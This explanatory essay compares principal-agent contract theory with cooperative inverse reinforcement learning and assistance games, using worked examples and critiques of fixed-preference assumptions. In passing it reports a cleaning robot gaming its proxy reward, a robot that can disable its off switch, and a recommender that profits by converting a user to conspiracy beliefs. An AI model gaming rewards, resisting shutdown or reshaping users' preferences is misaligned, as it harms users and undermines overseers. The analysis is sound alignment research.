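# Principal-agent economics, assistance games and the off-switch game: how far the analogy was the source, and how fruitful it was

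## Background: delegation in economics and objectives in AI

The principal-agent problem arises when one person relies on another to do something and cannot fully check how they do it. For example, an employee may want to work less than the employer would like, and the employer can see results more easily than effort. From the 1970s onward, economists modeled this situation mathematically, largely to find out how pay should depend on results.

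AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system do what the people it serves value. Between 2016 and 2021, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, linked alignment to principal-agent economics and built formal models of a machine that works for a human without fully knowing the human's goals. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game in which a human and a robot share the human's payoff, but only the human knows at the outset what that payoff is. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), the same four researchers asked when a robot that can disable its own off switch has a reason to leave the switch alone. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, the lead author of both papers, later called such models assistance games.

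### Principal, agent and contract

In 1973 the economist Stephen Ross defined an agency relationship as one in which one party, the agent, acts for or on behalf of another, the principal, in some domain of decisions. His examples ranged from employer and employee to the state and the governed. Bengt Holmström shared the 2016 Nobel prize in economics with Oliver Hart for work on contracts. In his prize lecture, *Pay for Performance and Beyond* (2016), he said delegation is difficult because the two parties' preferences differ and the principal measures performance imperfectly. If either problem were missing, delegation would be easy, because the principal would not need to monitor an agent who shared its preferences, and could simply pay for the right action if it could measure everything.

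In this literature, a contract is an agreement that sets what the principal will pay in each circumstance that both sides can observe and a court could confirm. The court's role matters because a boss may be sure that an employee slacked off but have no evidence to show a judge.

The standard example comes from Holmström's MIT course, *Lecture Slides* (2016). Suppose a shop owner hires a salesperson. The owner offers a wage formula, and the salesperson takes it or leaves it. If she takes it, she chooses a level of effort e. Luck then adds or subtracts something, and the month's output is

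x = e + ε,

where ε is random noise with an average of zero and a variance of σ². The owner sees x and cannot see e or ε, so a good month might mean hard work or a lucky run of customers. This is hidden action, which economists also call moral hazard.

The wage is a fixed sum F plus a share b of output. Effort e costs the salesperson the equivalent of e²/2 in money, so each additional unit is more unpleasant than the one before. An additional unit raises her expected pay by b and has a marginal cost of e, so she works harder until e = b. The fixed sum doesn't affect this choice, since she receives it whatever she does.

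On that reasoning the owner should set b = 1 and collect the largest possible output. What stops her is risk. The salesperson dislikes gambles, and a larger share of output exposes her to more of the luck. To put a price on this, economists ask what guaranteed payment she would find exactly as good as the gamble. In Holmström's version (normally distributed noise, and a salesperson whose attitude to a gamble does not change with her wealth) that payment is her expected wage, minus her cost of effort, minus ½·r·σ²·b², where r measures how averse she is to risk. The owner is indifferent to risk. Adding up what both of them get, and noticing that the wage merely moves money from one to the other, gives the total surplus:

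S = e − e²/2 − ½·r·σ²·b².

Set r·σ² = 1 and substitute e = b, and this shrinks to S = b − b². The arithmetic for a few values of b:

| Share of output b | Effort | Cost of effort | Cost of risk | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.188 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.281 | 0.281 | 0.188 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Owner can verify effort, pays a flat wage | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

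With a flat wage and unverifiable effort, the salesperson does nothing. With a full share she chooses the efficient effort, but the risk she bears cancels the entire gain. The best share is 0.5, which yields a surplus of 0.25. An owner who could verify effort would pay a flat wage on condition that e = 1, and the surplus would be 0.5. Hidden action therefore halves the value of the job in this example. Half of the loss comes from the risk the salesperson bears, and the other half from worthwhile work she doesn't do.

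The fixed sum F only divides the surplus. If the salesperson's next-best job is worth nothing to her, F is zero in this example and the owner keeps the whole 0.25. A better outside offer raises F but does not change b.

For any other amount of risk the best share is 1/(1 + r·σ²), so a noisier measure of effort or a more cautious employee calls for weaker incentives. A salesperson who does not mind risk at all should get b = 1 and a negative F, so she pays the owner 0.5 up front and keeps all the sales revenue. Economists call this selling the project to the agent. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018), which tries to bring contract theory to AI researchers, points out that the agent must also have enough money to buy the project.

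The owner in this model knows the formula she offered, so she can work out that e = 0.5 as well as the salesperson can. She learns nothing about effort from a good month, but she still pays more for one because a wage that ignored output would reduce effort to zero. Her problem is that she can't write effort into an enforceable agreement.

The figure of 0.25 is the best result only among wages that rise in a straight line with output. With normally distributed noise, a contract can in theory do better by paying a constant wage and imposing a severe penalty if output falls so low that a diligent salesperson would almost never get there. The economist James Mirrlees found that such contracts can come as close as one likes to the full 0.5. Holmström's lectures caution against using them, because real agents act many times and see the results as they come in. A salesperson with a monthly quota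 works hard when she is just short of it, coasts once she has passed it, and gives up if it is out of reach. Holmström and Paul Milgrom proved in 1987 that, under the assumptions above, a straight-line wage is optimal for an agent who can adjust effort along the way. Schemes should therefore be simpler when agents have more freedom to respond to them.

The other main term is hidden information, which means that one party knows something relevant that the other does not. For instance, a salesperson may know before signing her contract that her territory is full of eager customers. Textbooks used to treat hidden action and hidden information as separate categories. Holmström prefers to ask whether the two sides knew the same things when they signed. If they did not, the problem is adverse selection, even if it also involves actions that the principal cannot see. In the usual economic examples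 the agent is the better-informed party, but in the Berkeley models it is the principal, because she knows what she values and the machine does not.

Later economists extended the example to jobs with several tasks, some hard to measure, to contracts that don't cover every circumstance, and to who should have the authority to decide. Much of what AI researchers have borrowed comes from these extensions.

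### Objectives in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of AI in which a system learns, usually by trial and error, to behave in ways that earn a high score. The reward function is the rule that produces the score by assigning a number to every combination of a situation and an action. Designers make mistakes in writing these rules. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues repeat a textbook example in which a cleaning robot earns reward for each bit of dirt it picks up, so its best strategy is to keep dumping the dirt and picking it up again. The dirt count is a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in for what the designer wanted, presumably a clean floor.

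A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard mathematical setting for such a problem. Hadfield-Menell's doctoral thesis, *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), defines an MDP as a set of states of the world, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A solution is a policy, a rule that picks an action in each state. The best policy maximizes the expected sum over time of γᵗ·R(sₜ, aₜ), where R is the reward function, sₜ the state and aₜ the action at time t.

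In a partially observed Markov decision process (POMDP), the system does not see the state, only observations that depend on it. From these it maintains a belief, which is a probability for each possible state. An optimal policy can choose actions using this belief alone, without any other information about the past. Exact solutions are far harder to compute than for an ordinary MDP. POMDPs matter for alignment because the hidden part of the state can be what a person wants.

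Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from observed behavior, usually on the assumption that the person observed acts optimally or nearly so. This reverses the usual problem of computing the best behavior for a given reward function. The inferred reward function is rarely unique, because the same behavior can be optimal under many reward functions.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, also infers a reward, but from people's judgments. People compare pairs of a model's outputs and mark the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and the training algorithm then adjusts the first model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Hadfield-Menell describes an early version by Paul Christiano and colleagues, in which people compared short stretches of a system's behavior and the algorithm selected the pairs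 it was least certain about. AI companies later adapted the method to large language models.

### The analogy, and two claims about it

Put side by side, the two vocabularies match up well enough:

| Delegation to an employee | Delegation to a machine |
|---|---|
| Employer (principal) | Designer or user |
| Employee (agent) | AI system |
| Wage formula | Reward function |
| Effort | Behavior |
| Output, a noisy sign of effort | Score, a proxy for what the designer wants |

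The closest parallel is between the wage and the reward function. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield observe that a contract covering every contingency would fix the agent's reward for every action in every state of the world. A reward function has the same form. They add that neither contract drafters nor AI designers can foresee every contingency, so in both fields the written rule normally differs from the real aim.

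The other rows are looser, as the shop example shows. A program that replaces the salesperson has no aversion to effort or risk unless someone builds that in. So r is zero, the designer can set b = 1 without loss, and the trade-off that cost the owner half her surplus disappears. The remaining difficulty is measuring the right thing, which the example assumed away. The owner wanted sales, and x was a noisy but unbiased count of them, whereas the cleaning robot's designer had an exact count of something other than what the designer wanted.

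Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wrote that economists' agents are people with desires of their own, while misalignment in AI comes entirely from the machine's lack of information, because designers could program in the correct reward function if they could state it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield accept this contrast but qualify it. Once a system is optimizing a reward function that differs from what people want, they argue, each side does better by its own measure at the other's expense, which is a conflict of interest of the kind economists study. How much of the economics applies to a given system depends a good deal on which description fits it.

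The resemblance has encouraged two claims that need different evidence. One is the historical claim that assistance games and the off-switch game took their structure from principal-agent theory. There is some reason to doubt this. Hadfield-Menell put "principal–agent" in the title of his thesis, but wrote in it that the technical starting point was inverse reinforcement learning, a tool from computer science.

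The other claim is that the analogy was fruitful, meaning that it led researchers to results, methods or practices they would otherwise have missed or found later. This could be true even if economics was not the source, since researchers may notice a parallel after building a model and then use it to borrow theorems. Economics could also have been the source of elegant models that led to nothing useful. Citations are weak evidence of fruitfulness, because companies that train large models can cite assistance games and still train their models by other methods.

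## Assistance games: a principal-agent problem in which the designer writes the agent's payoff

In 2016, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a mathematical game in which the machine has the same payoff as the human but has to learn what that payoff is. This would remedy misalignment if misalignment came only from the machine's ignorance of what people want.

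Assistance games were designed to fix two faults in ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. The first is that the robot may adopt the human's reward function as its own. A robot that watched someone fetch coffee every morning, and correctly inferred that getting coffee scores highly, would then fetch coffee for itself. The designer would rather have a robot whose fixed aim is to maximize reward for the human, and which does this better as it learns more. The second fault is the assumption that the person acts efficiently, as if nobody were learning from her. Someone teaching a newcomer to make coffee would instead explain the steps, point out the cupboard with the spare supplies, and let the newcomer try, even if the first cup is undrinkable.

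### The game, element by element

The formal definition has eight elements. The right-hand column shows each one in an example from the same researchers, in which a human and a robot make office supplies. The human first makes two items, and the robot then makes a much larger batch.

| Element | What it is | In the office |
|---|---|---|
| S | The possible states of the world | How many paperclips and staples there are, and which round it is |
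| Aᴴ | The human's possible actions | Two staples, one of each, or two paperclips |
| Aᴿ | The robot's possible actions | 90 staples, 50 of each, or 90 paperclips |
| T | The probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions | New items join the stock and the next round begins |
| Θ | The possible values of θ, a number or list of numbers that describes the human's preferences | Every number from 0 to 1 |
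| R | The reward function, which depends on the state, both actions and θ | θ for each paperclip and 1 − θ for each staple |
| P₀ | The probability of each starting state and each θ | No stock, and every θ equally likely |
| γ | The discount factor | 1, so later items count in full |

Before play starts, chance draws a starting state and a value of θ from P₀. The human and the robot both know P₀, but only the human sees θ. In each round both players see the current state, choose their actions, and then see what the other did. Both receive the reward R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), and chance picks the next state according to T, while θ stays the same.

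In CIRL, the robot receives rewards but does not observe them. Each player chooses actions based on past states and actions, and the human's choices can also depend on θ. If the robot could observe past rewards, it could often work out θ from them, and the human would have little to teach it.

The value of a pair of policies is the expected discounted sum of rewards, given the initial distribution P₀. An optimal pair has the highest value. The definition does not require the human to teach or the robot to learn. When they do, it is because a better-informed robot gets more reward for both.

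The office example belongs to a subclass that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call apprenticeship games. These have a learning phase, in which the human acts (and the robot may too), and then a deployment phase, in which the robot acts alone.

### When it pays to teach

Let θ be 0.52, so the human likes paperclips slightly more than staples. Two paperclips are worth 1.04 to her, one of each is worth 1, and two staples are worth 0.96, so she would make two paperclips if she ignored the robot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this way of acting demonstration by expert. Many IRL algorithms assume that the human acts this way, or does so with some noise.

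A robot that makes the same assumption concludes from the human's two paperclips that θ is above 0.5. Every value from 0 to 1 was equally likely at the start, so every value from 0.5 to 1 is now equally likely, and the average is 0.75. Because the robot will get no more evidence before it acts, its best policy is to act as if θ were exactly 0.75. Ninety paperclips are then worth 67.5 and fifty of each are worth 50, so the robot makes ninety paperclips. The human ends up with 92 paperclips and no staples, which at her true θ of 0.52 are worth 92 × 0.52 = 47.84.

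If she instead makes one of each, the robot concludes that θ is 0.5. At that value, ninety of either item are worth 45 and fifty of each are worth 50, so the robot makes fifty of each. She ends up with 51 paperclips and 51 staples, worth 51 in total. Her choice loses 0.04 in the first round and gains 3.2 in the second.

To find out when this pays, note that her first move in effect selects one of three final stocks. Two staples lead to 92 staples, worth 92(1 − θ). One of each leads to 51 of each, worth 51 whatever θ is. Two paperclips lead to 92 paperclips, worth 92θ. One of each is therefore best when both of these hold:

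51 ≥ 92θ, which means θ ≤ 51/92, and

51 ≥ 92(1 − θ), which means θ ≥ 41/92.

The interval runs from about 0.446 to about 0.554. A human who acted as if alone would make one of each only at exactly 0.5.

| θ | Choice if she ignores the robot | Total that follows | Total if she makes one of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | Two staples | 55.20 | 51 |
| 0.45 | Two staples | 50.60 | 51 |
| 0.49 | Two staples | 46.92 | 51 |
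| 0.52 | Two paperclips | 47.84 | 51 |
| 0.55 | Two paperclips | 50.60 | 51 |
| 0.60 | Two paperclips | 55.20 | 51 |

The robot doesn't need to change its responses when she starts to teach. If she makes one of each, θ is between 0.446 and 0.554, and since the average is still 0.5, fifty of each is still best. If she makes two paperclips, θ is above 0.554, with an average of about 0.78, so ninety paperclips are still best. Each player's policy is a best response to the other's, so the pair is an equilibrium. Expert demonstration is not part of an equilibrium, because once the robot responds to it, the human can do better by departing from it.

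Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used this example to prove only that in some apprenticeship games, expert demonstration is not the human's best response. Averaged over all values of θ, the total is 69 if she ignores the robot and about 69.27 if she teaches, an improvement of less than half a percent. Teaching changes her action in about 11 percent of cases and never adds more than 5 to the total. How much teaching matters in practice depends on the task.

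### Why the best pair of policies is easier to find than it looks

The decentralized POMDP is computer scientists' general model for several actors who share a goal but see different things. It is hard to solve, and the running time of general methods grows doubly exponentially. One reason is that each actor must estimate what the others have seen and what they think it has seen. If two actors each receive one of four private signals per round, then after ten rounds each has about a million possible histories, which makes about a trillion possible pairs.

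CIRL avoids this because the robot has no private information and the human has only one private fact, θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues could therefore borrow a technique from the control theorists Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis, which replaces the two players with an imaginary coordinator. The coordinator sees the states and both players' past actions, but not θ. In each round it gives the robot an action and gives the human a rule that assigns an action to every possible value of θ. In the office, the rule could be "two staples below 0.446, one of each up to 0.554, two paperclips above that." The human then takes the action the rule assigns to her θ.

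The best coordinator does exactly as well as the best pair of players. The coordinator can issue instructions that reproduce any pair of policies, and each player has seen everything the coordinator has seen, so each can work out its instructions without hearing them. Because the coordinator is a single actor with incomplete information, its problem is an ordinary POMDP. Each hidden state combines a world state with a value of θ, so there are |S|·|Θ| hidden states. With 100 world states and ten possible preferences, that comes to 1,000, however long the game lasts.

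By the same argument, there is an optimal pair of policies in which the robot's action depends only on the current state and its belief about θ, while the human's action depends on those two things and on θ itself. An optimal policy for a POMDP needs only the current belief. The coordinator sees the state of the world, so it is uncertain only about θ, and it has the same evidence about θ as the robot. The robot can therefore ignore the rest of the history, and statisticians would call its belief a sufficient statistic. The human can compute that belief because she has seen all of the robot's evidence.

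To update that belief, the robot needs to know the human's whole policy, including what she would have done if her preferences had been different. If she chooses one of each, θ is exactly 0.5 when she is ignoring the robot, but it could be anywhere in the interval when she is teaching. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) identifies this dependence on the whole policy as a distinctive feature of assistance games.

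The reduction can leave the coordinator with a very large number of instructions to consider. In his thesis, Hadfield-Menell uses a cooking game in which each player can prepare bread, meat, tomatoes or nothing, and the human wants one of two recipes. There are 4² = 16 possible rules for the human, and combining them with the robot's four actions gives 64 instructions per round. The thesis has 32, apparently a slip. With ten recipes there would be over four million. Later algorithms avoid most of this by computing the human's best reply to each robot plan instead of listing all her rules.

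A harder problem is that the calculation chooses policies for both players, but nobody can program the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede this, though they suggest that the solutions might help train people to be better teachers.

### A test with simulated teachers

To test whether teaching could matter more than it does in the office example, they built a navigation task on a grid. In the first half of the time steps, a simulated human steers the robot. In the second half, the robot starts from a random square and moves on its own. The reward for a square is a weighted sum of features, each measuring how close the square is to some fixed point. The weights, θ, are drawn at random between −1 and 1. The robot knows the points and infers the weights with maximum-entropy IRL, which models people as choosing good paths more often than bad ones, but not always the best.

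The simulated human followed one of two policies. The expert policy collected as much reward as possible during the demonstration. The instructive policy chose the path τ that maximized

φ(τ)·θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖².

Here φ(τ) is the total of each feature along the path, so the first term is the reward collected on the way. φ_θ is the totals the robot would expect from a person with preferences θ, and the second term penalizes paths that would give the robot a different impression. η sets the weight on communication, and the researchers tuned it by cross-validation. In their illustrated example, the expert went straight to the best square and stayed there, so the robot learned little besides that square's location. The instructive path visited both high-reward areas.

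They ran both policies with three features and with ten, using 500 random reward functions in each condition and the same reward functions for both policies. Their main measure was regret, the reward the robot would have collected if it had known θ minus the reward it did collect. Lower is better in every row:

| Measure | Expert, 3 features | Instructive, 3 features | Expert, 10 features | Instructive, 10 features |
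|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regret | 11.3 | 0.2 | 16.1 | 4.3 |
| Mismatch between predicted and true paths (KL divergence) | 5.53 | 0.1 | 6.2 | 2.4 |
| Distance between inferred and true rewards | 9.7 | 1.0 | 15.3 | 13.3 |

Instructive demonstration cut regret by about 98 percent with three features and by about 73 percent with ten, far larger effects than in the office. With ten features, the robot's estimate of the reward function was only slightly better (13.3 against 15.3), but its actions were much better. Presumably the instructive path corrected the errors that affected where the robot went.

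A follow-up varied how rational the robot expected the human to be, and regret was lowest at an intermediate setting. A robot that expects random behavior learns nothing from a demonstration, and one that expects perfect behavior can't distinguish the many reward functions that share the same best path.

The differences were highly significant statistically, but that means little with 500 simulated cases per condition. A more serious limit is that no people took part. The simulated human knew θ exactly and knew which algorithm the robot was running, whereas real users will often know neither. The experiment therefore cannot test Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' prediction that experienced users of such systems will give demonstrations that teach well but earn less immediate reward. A user study by Carroll and colleagues, described in Hadfield-Menell's thesis, provides a little evidence for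 the prediction, since participants showed signs of teaching as they came to understand their artificial partner.

### The human as part of the environment

Fern, Natarajan and colleagues formally modeled a machine that helps a person whose goal it doesn't know nearly a decade before CIRL. Their paper, *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, appeared in 2007 and in a longer version in 2014. The assistant watches a person pursue a goal and picks actions that lower the overall cost of reaching it. The 2014 version calls this model a hidden-goal MDP. The assistant can see the person's actions but not the goal, which is a hidden part of the state, so its problem is a POMDP. The paper uses "agent" for the person being helped, which is confusing for readers who come from economics.

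Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the hidden-goal MDP as a special case of CIRL in which θ stands for a particular goal state. The two groups differ mainly in how they model the human. Fern and colleagues include the person's policy in the model alongside the environment, as a fixed description of how someone with each goal behaves. The assistant infers the goal from that behavior, but the person never adjusts the behavior to suit what the assistant believes.

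The cooking game shows the difference. A sandwich needs two units of bread and one of meat, and tomato soup needs one of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes. The robot starts with bread. A human who ignores the robot may start with meat, and since both recipes use bread and meat, the robot then has to guess what to make next. A human who takes the robot's ignorance into account starts with tomatoes if she wants soup and bread if she wants a sandwich, and either meal is ready in two rounds instead of three. Soup also needs bread, but she would have started with tomatoes for soup, so a robot that expects to be taught can conclude from bread that she wants a sandwich.

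Modeling the human as part of the environment lets designers estimate the human's policy by watching people, and the two sides don't have to agree on anything beforehand. But Fern and colleagues proved that choosing the best assistance is PSPACE-complete even when every action has a predictable result, so computer scientists think the problem has no fast general solution. The model also becomes inaccurate if people change their behavior once they have an assistant, which they probably will.

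For the comparison with economics, the human's role matters more than the complexity. A principal chooses how to deal with an agent and expects the agent to respond. The person in a hidden-goal MDP makes no such choice. CIRL has two decision makers, so it makes sense to ask what kind of economic relationship they have.

### What the shared payoff removes

CIRL turns the shop example around by making the robot's payoff equal to the human's before play begins.

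| | Shop owner and salesperson | Human and robot in CIRL |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own desires | Less effort, less risk | None apart from the human's reward |
| Wage | Chosen by the owner to influence effort | No wage |
| Participation | The job must be at least as good as the salesperson's next-best offer | The robot has no other offer |
| Incentive constraint | She stops when more effort no longer pays her, so the owner has to plan around e = b | The robot gains from exactly what the human gains from |
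| Hidden action | The owner cannot see effort | Each player sees the other's actions |
| Hidden information | Usually the salesperson knows more | The human knows θ and the robot does not |

A salesperson who cared only about the total surplus and did not mind risk would choose the efficient effort without any wage. All the economics in the first four rows of the table exists to deal with agents who care about other things or mind risk.

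Only the last row remains, and the usual economics fits even that badly. Holmström's test for adverse selection is whether the two sides knew the same things when they signed. CIRL does not involve adverse selection by this test, because an optimal pair is the best the players can do if they coordinate before the human learns θ. Economists have also studied principals who know more than their agents, but those principals, unlike the human in CIRL, may have reasons to hide what they know, since the agent could use it against them.

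Holmström's remark that delegation is easy when the agent shares the principal's preferences also assumes that the agent knows what those preferences are. The robot in the office shares the human's preferences completely but doesn't know exactly what they are, so it makes ninety paperclips when she would rather have had fifty of each.

### A team with a signaling problem

Team theory is the economic theory of people who want the same thing but know different things. Jacob Marschak, who began it, called the team "a particularly simple form of organization" in *Elements for a Theory of Teams* (1955), a first step toward a general theory of organizations. According to *Economic Analysis of Teams* (2006), his later book with Roy Radner defined a team as an organization whose members have only common interests. Radner's (2018) entry on teams in *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics* adds that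 the members have common beliefs, control different decisions, and may base those decisions on different information.

CIRL meets each of these conditions. The players have one reward function and one prior, P₀. They control different actions, and only the human sees θ. Radner places the theory of teams between the theory of individual decisions under uncertainty and the theory of games, and the coordinator argument connects the two by converting a two-player game into one actor's decision. The mathematical link to team theory is also quite direct. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) lists the work of Nayyar and his coauthors under team decision theory, next to a 1962 paper by Radner.

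*Incentives in Teams* (Groves 1973) connects the two branches of economics. Groves wrote that standard team problems have no incentive problem because they have no conflict of interest. Real employees have other interests, so he assumed the head of an organization wants pay rules that make employees act as if they were a team. He began with two familiar rules. Under the first, the head pays a wage only for the right decision, and so must know what that decision was. Under the second, the head pays each employee a salary plus a share of the organization's payoff. This requires much less information, but one employee's bad decision reduces everyone's pay. His main result concerned a conglomerate whose unit managers might gain by sending false reports to the center. He found pay rules that induce them to report truthfully and decide well, without requiring the head to know anything extra.

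All this effort goes into producing the situation that CIRL starts from. The robot resembles an employee on a very generous profit-sharing plan, except that nobody pays it or needs to measure the profit, because the robot acts on its own estimate of the profit.

The case for calling CIRL a principal-agent problem rests mostly on roles. Ross's definition requires only that one party act on behalf of another, and the robot does. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also label the human "principal" and the robot "agent" in their definition of CIRL. But these roles don't distinguish CIRL from a team, because a team can have a boss too. Groves noted that the payoff of an organization modeled as a team can reflect the preferences of its head. Because CIRL has no conflict of interest, theorems about wages, risk and effort don't apply to it.

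Principal-agent economics is relevant to an earlier step, when a designer tries to give the machine the human's payoff and may fail. CIRL assumes that the designer succeeds, in which case the theory of teams describes what happens next. If the machine ends up with some other payoff, there is a conflict of interest again, and the economics of incentives matters for the reasons that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield gave.

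Even then, wages would not solve the robot's problem of interpreting the human's actions, which both produce reward and carry information about θ. Game theorists study this as signaling with common interests, in which one player knows something, the other sees only what the first player does, and both want the second player to respond well.

Hadfield-Menell's thesis gives an example in which two players with the same payoff can fail to coordinate. The human demonstrates in a landscape without lava, and the robot later has to choose between a region with lava and one without. The human either likes lava or dislikes it to the same degree, and in both cases she has at least two equally good paths for her demonstration. If she picks between them at random, the robot learns nothing about lava and has to guess. If the robot ignores her choice of path, she has no reason to choose differently. Each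 player is then responding as well as possible to the other, but both would do better if they agreed that the first path means she likes lava and the second means she dislikes it. The opposite code would work just as well, but if she uses one code and the robot uses the other, the robot always goes to the wrong region.

Finding an optimal pair of policies is only part of a solution, because two players who each compute a pair separately may arrive at different pairs. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, including Stuart Russell, one of the inventors of CIRL, studied players who must learn to coordinate over many rounds. The human's preferences can change from round to round, and the assistant sees her action and the resulting reward but never her preferences. The researchers proved that, if a standard conjecture in complexity theory holds, no algorithm with a practical running time can guarantee,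 in the long run, more than 1 − 1/e (about 63 percent) of the reward that the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. This limit holds even if one program chooses both players' policies.

Their own algorithms reach that level, and do so faster if the two sides start with a shared code that translates sequences of human actions into policies for the assistant. The shortfall after T rounds grows roughly as T to the power 3/4 without the code and roughly as the square root of T with it. Ignoring constants, the shortfall after 10,000 rounds is 1,000 without the code and 100 with it.

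## Two premises tested: that people have a reward function and that designers can install it

CIRL can treat a human and a machine as a team only if the human already has a stable reward function and knows what it is, and the designer can make the machine pursue it. Philosophers and AI researchers have long disputed the first premise, and the behavior of large trained models casts doubt on the second.

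### Values that no single number can rank

Given any two outcomes, a reward function either scores one higher or scores both the same. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that some hard choices don't work like this. Their example is a person who can stay in a democratic country, where she faces a severe risk of poverty, or emigrate to one that offers material security but no political freedom. She may be unable to say which is better, yet not regard them as equally good. Philosophers call such values incommensurable.

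A small raise distinguishes this from a tie. If the two options were exactly equal, a slightly higher salary in the second country would decide the choice. Someone who is still torn after the raise did not regard the options as equal.

This causes trouble for reward learning. The usual model of human choice, called Boltzmann rationality, sets the probability of picking A over B at

1 / (1 + exp(−β(U(A) − U(B)))),

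where U is the person's utility and β measures how reliably she picks the better option. Let B be staying, A emigrating, and A+ emigrating with the raise. Suppose an interviewer makes her answer many times, and she picks A over B half the time, A+ over B half the time, and A+ over A every time. By the formula, the first result means U(A) = U(B) and the second means U(A+) = U(B). So U(A+) = U(A), which contradicts the third. A learning algorithm will choose some compromise and treat the misfit as her mistakes.

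Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) proved in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that a human who must choose between options she cannot compare will look imperfectly rational to the robot, because she may choose differently on different occasions. RLHF raters are often in this position, since the form makes them pick one of two answers and has no option for "I can't compare these." In an assistance game, a robot that takes the human for an unreliable judge has less reason to leave decisions to her.

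*The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026), a philosophical preprint, makes the more radical objection that an assistance game can represent uncertainty about which utility function a person has, but not the possibility that she has none. Following the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, Spizzirri holds that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure, so the function the robot is trying to estimate does not exist, and observing the person for longer would not help.

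One reply is to score each option on several values instead of giving it a single number. Suppose the robot scores freedom and security separately, with staying at (9, 2), emigrating at (2, 8), and emigrating with the raise at (2, 9). The raise then improves on plain emigration, and neither version of emigrating beats staying on both values, which matches all three of her answers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend representations of this kind, and Benavoli and colleagues conclude that an assistance game must allow incomplete preferences.

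Spizzirri objects that this only postpones the problem, since the robot must eventually act. It must then apply hidden weights, pick arbitrarily, or ask the human each time, and he thinks asking is impractical for a system that makes many decisions. But an arbitrary pick between truly incomparable options does no harm by the person's own standards, and she faces the same difficulty when she chooses alone. And few of the thousands of choices a machine might make for her resemble emigration. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept single-number rewards for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people readily trade quality against cost. For hard cases, they want an assistant to inform the person and let her decide. Incommensurability therefore makes CIRL a poor model for some tasks but leaves it usable for many everyday ones.

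### Preferences that the machine can change

In CIRL, θ never changes during the game. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption by extending the Markov decision process so that the person's reward function can change over time, partly because of what the AI does. Two of CIRL's inventors, Stuart Russell and Anca Dragan, co-wrote the paper.

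In their example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob, who doesn't want to see them. He rates the first one −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later one +100. If the system adds up his ratings as he gives them, H rounds of conspiracy content total −100 + 100(H − 1) = 100(H − 2). Over ten rounds the total is 800, so the system does best by converting him.

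An obvious remedy, scoring everything by Bob's original preferences, protects him if he starts out as a skeptic. But if he starts out as a believer, the system will feed him conspiracy theories indefinitely, even if he would otherwise have lost interest. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in." They compared eight definitions of alignment for changing preferences and found fault with each. Some rewarded the system for objectionable influence, and others were so restrictive that in many settings the best policy was to do nothing.

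A robot that shares Bob's payoff as he experiences it has an incentive to replace that payoff with one that is easier to satisfy. Bob and the robot would agree at every moment after the change, but the robot would still have betrayed the Bob of the first round.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues avoid this difficulty in their assistance games, where the human's preference can change every round, by having nature fix the whole sequence before play. The assistant can therefore follow these changes but cannot cause them. They also proved fundamental limits on learning to assist when preferences may depend on earlier rounds.

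Some changes in preference are harmless because the person has learned something, and a machine could handle these by aiming at what she would want if better informed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider this a partial solution, since it doesn't help with people whose tastes drift or who have adapted to an oppressive or addictive environment. In those cases, neither the earlier nor the later preferences are better informed. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes that when a person's preferences are uncertain or unstable, a system should favor actions that preserve her future options. This seems sensible, though somebody still has to judge which options are worth preserving.

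### A human who is still learning what she wants

CIRL also assumes that the human knows θ. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies a person who has fixed tastes but has to discover them. In a multi-armed bandit problem, someone repeatedly picks one of several options with unknown average payoffs. In the assistive version, the human asks for an option, the robot decides which one she gets, and only she experiences the reward.

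Suppose she knows that her usual coffee is worth 0.5 a cup. Each cup of a new coffee has an 80 percent chance of being worth 1 and is otherwise worth 0. She tries the new one first and afterwards asks for whichever has the better average so far. If the first cup is bad, which happens one time in five, she goes back to her usual coffee permanently and loses an average of 0.3 a cup. A robot that assumes she knows her own taste, and serves what she has asked for most often (or most recently, in a tie), will then serve her the usual coffee forever. Chan and colleagues proved that such a robot can fail in this way with a human who always picks what has done best so far.

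A robot can do better if it knows the human is learning. Under the best policies in their experiments, the robot first made her try different options, then watched what she asked for, and finally settled on the option that seemed best. They also proved that assistance can work in the long run if she asks most often for the option with the best average so far.

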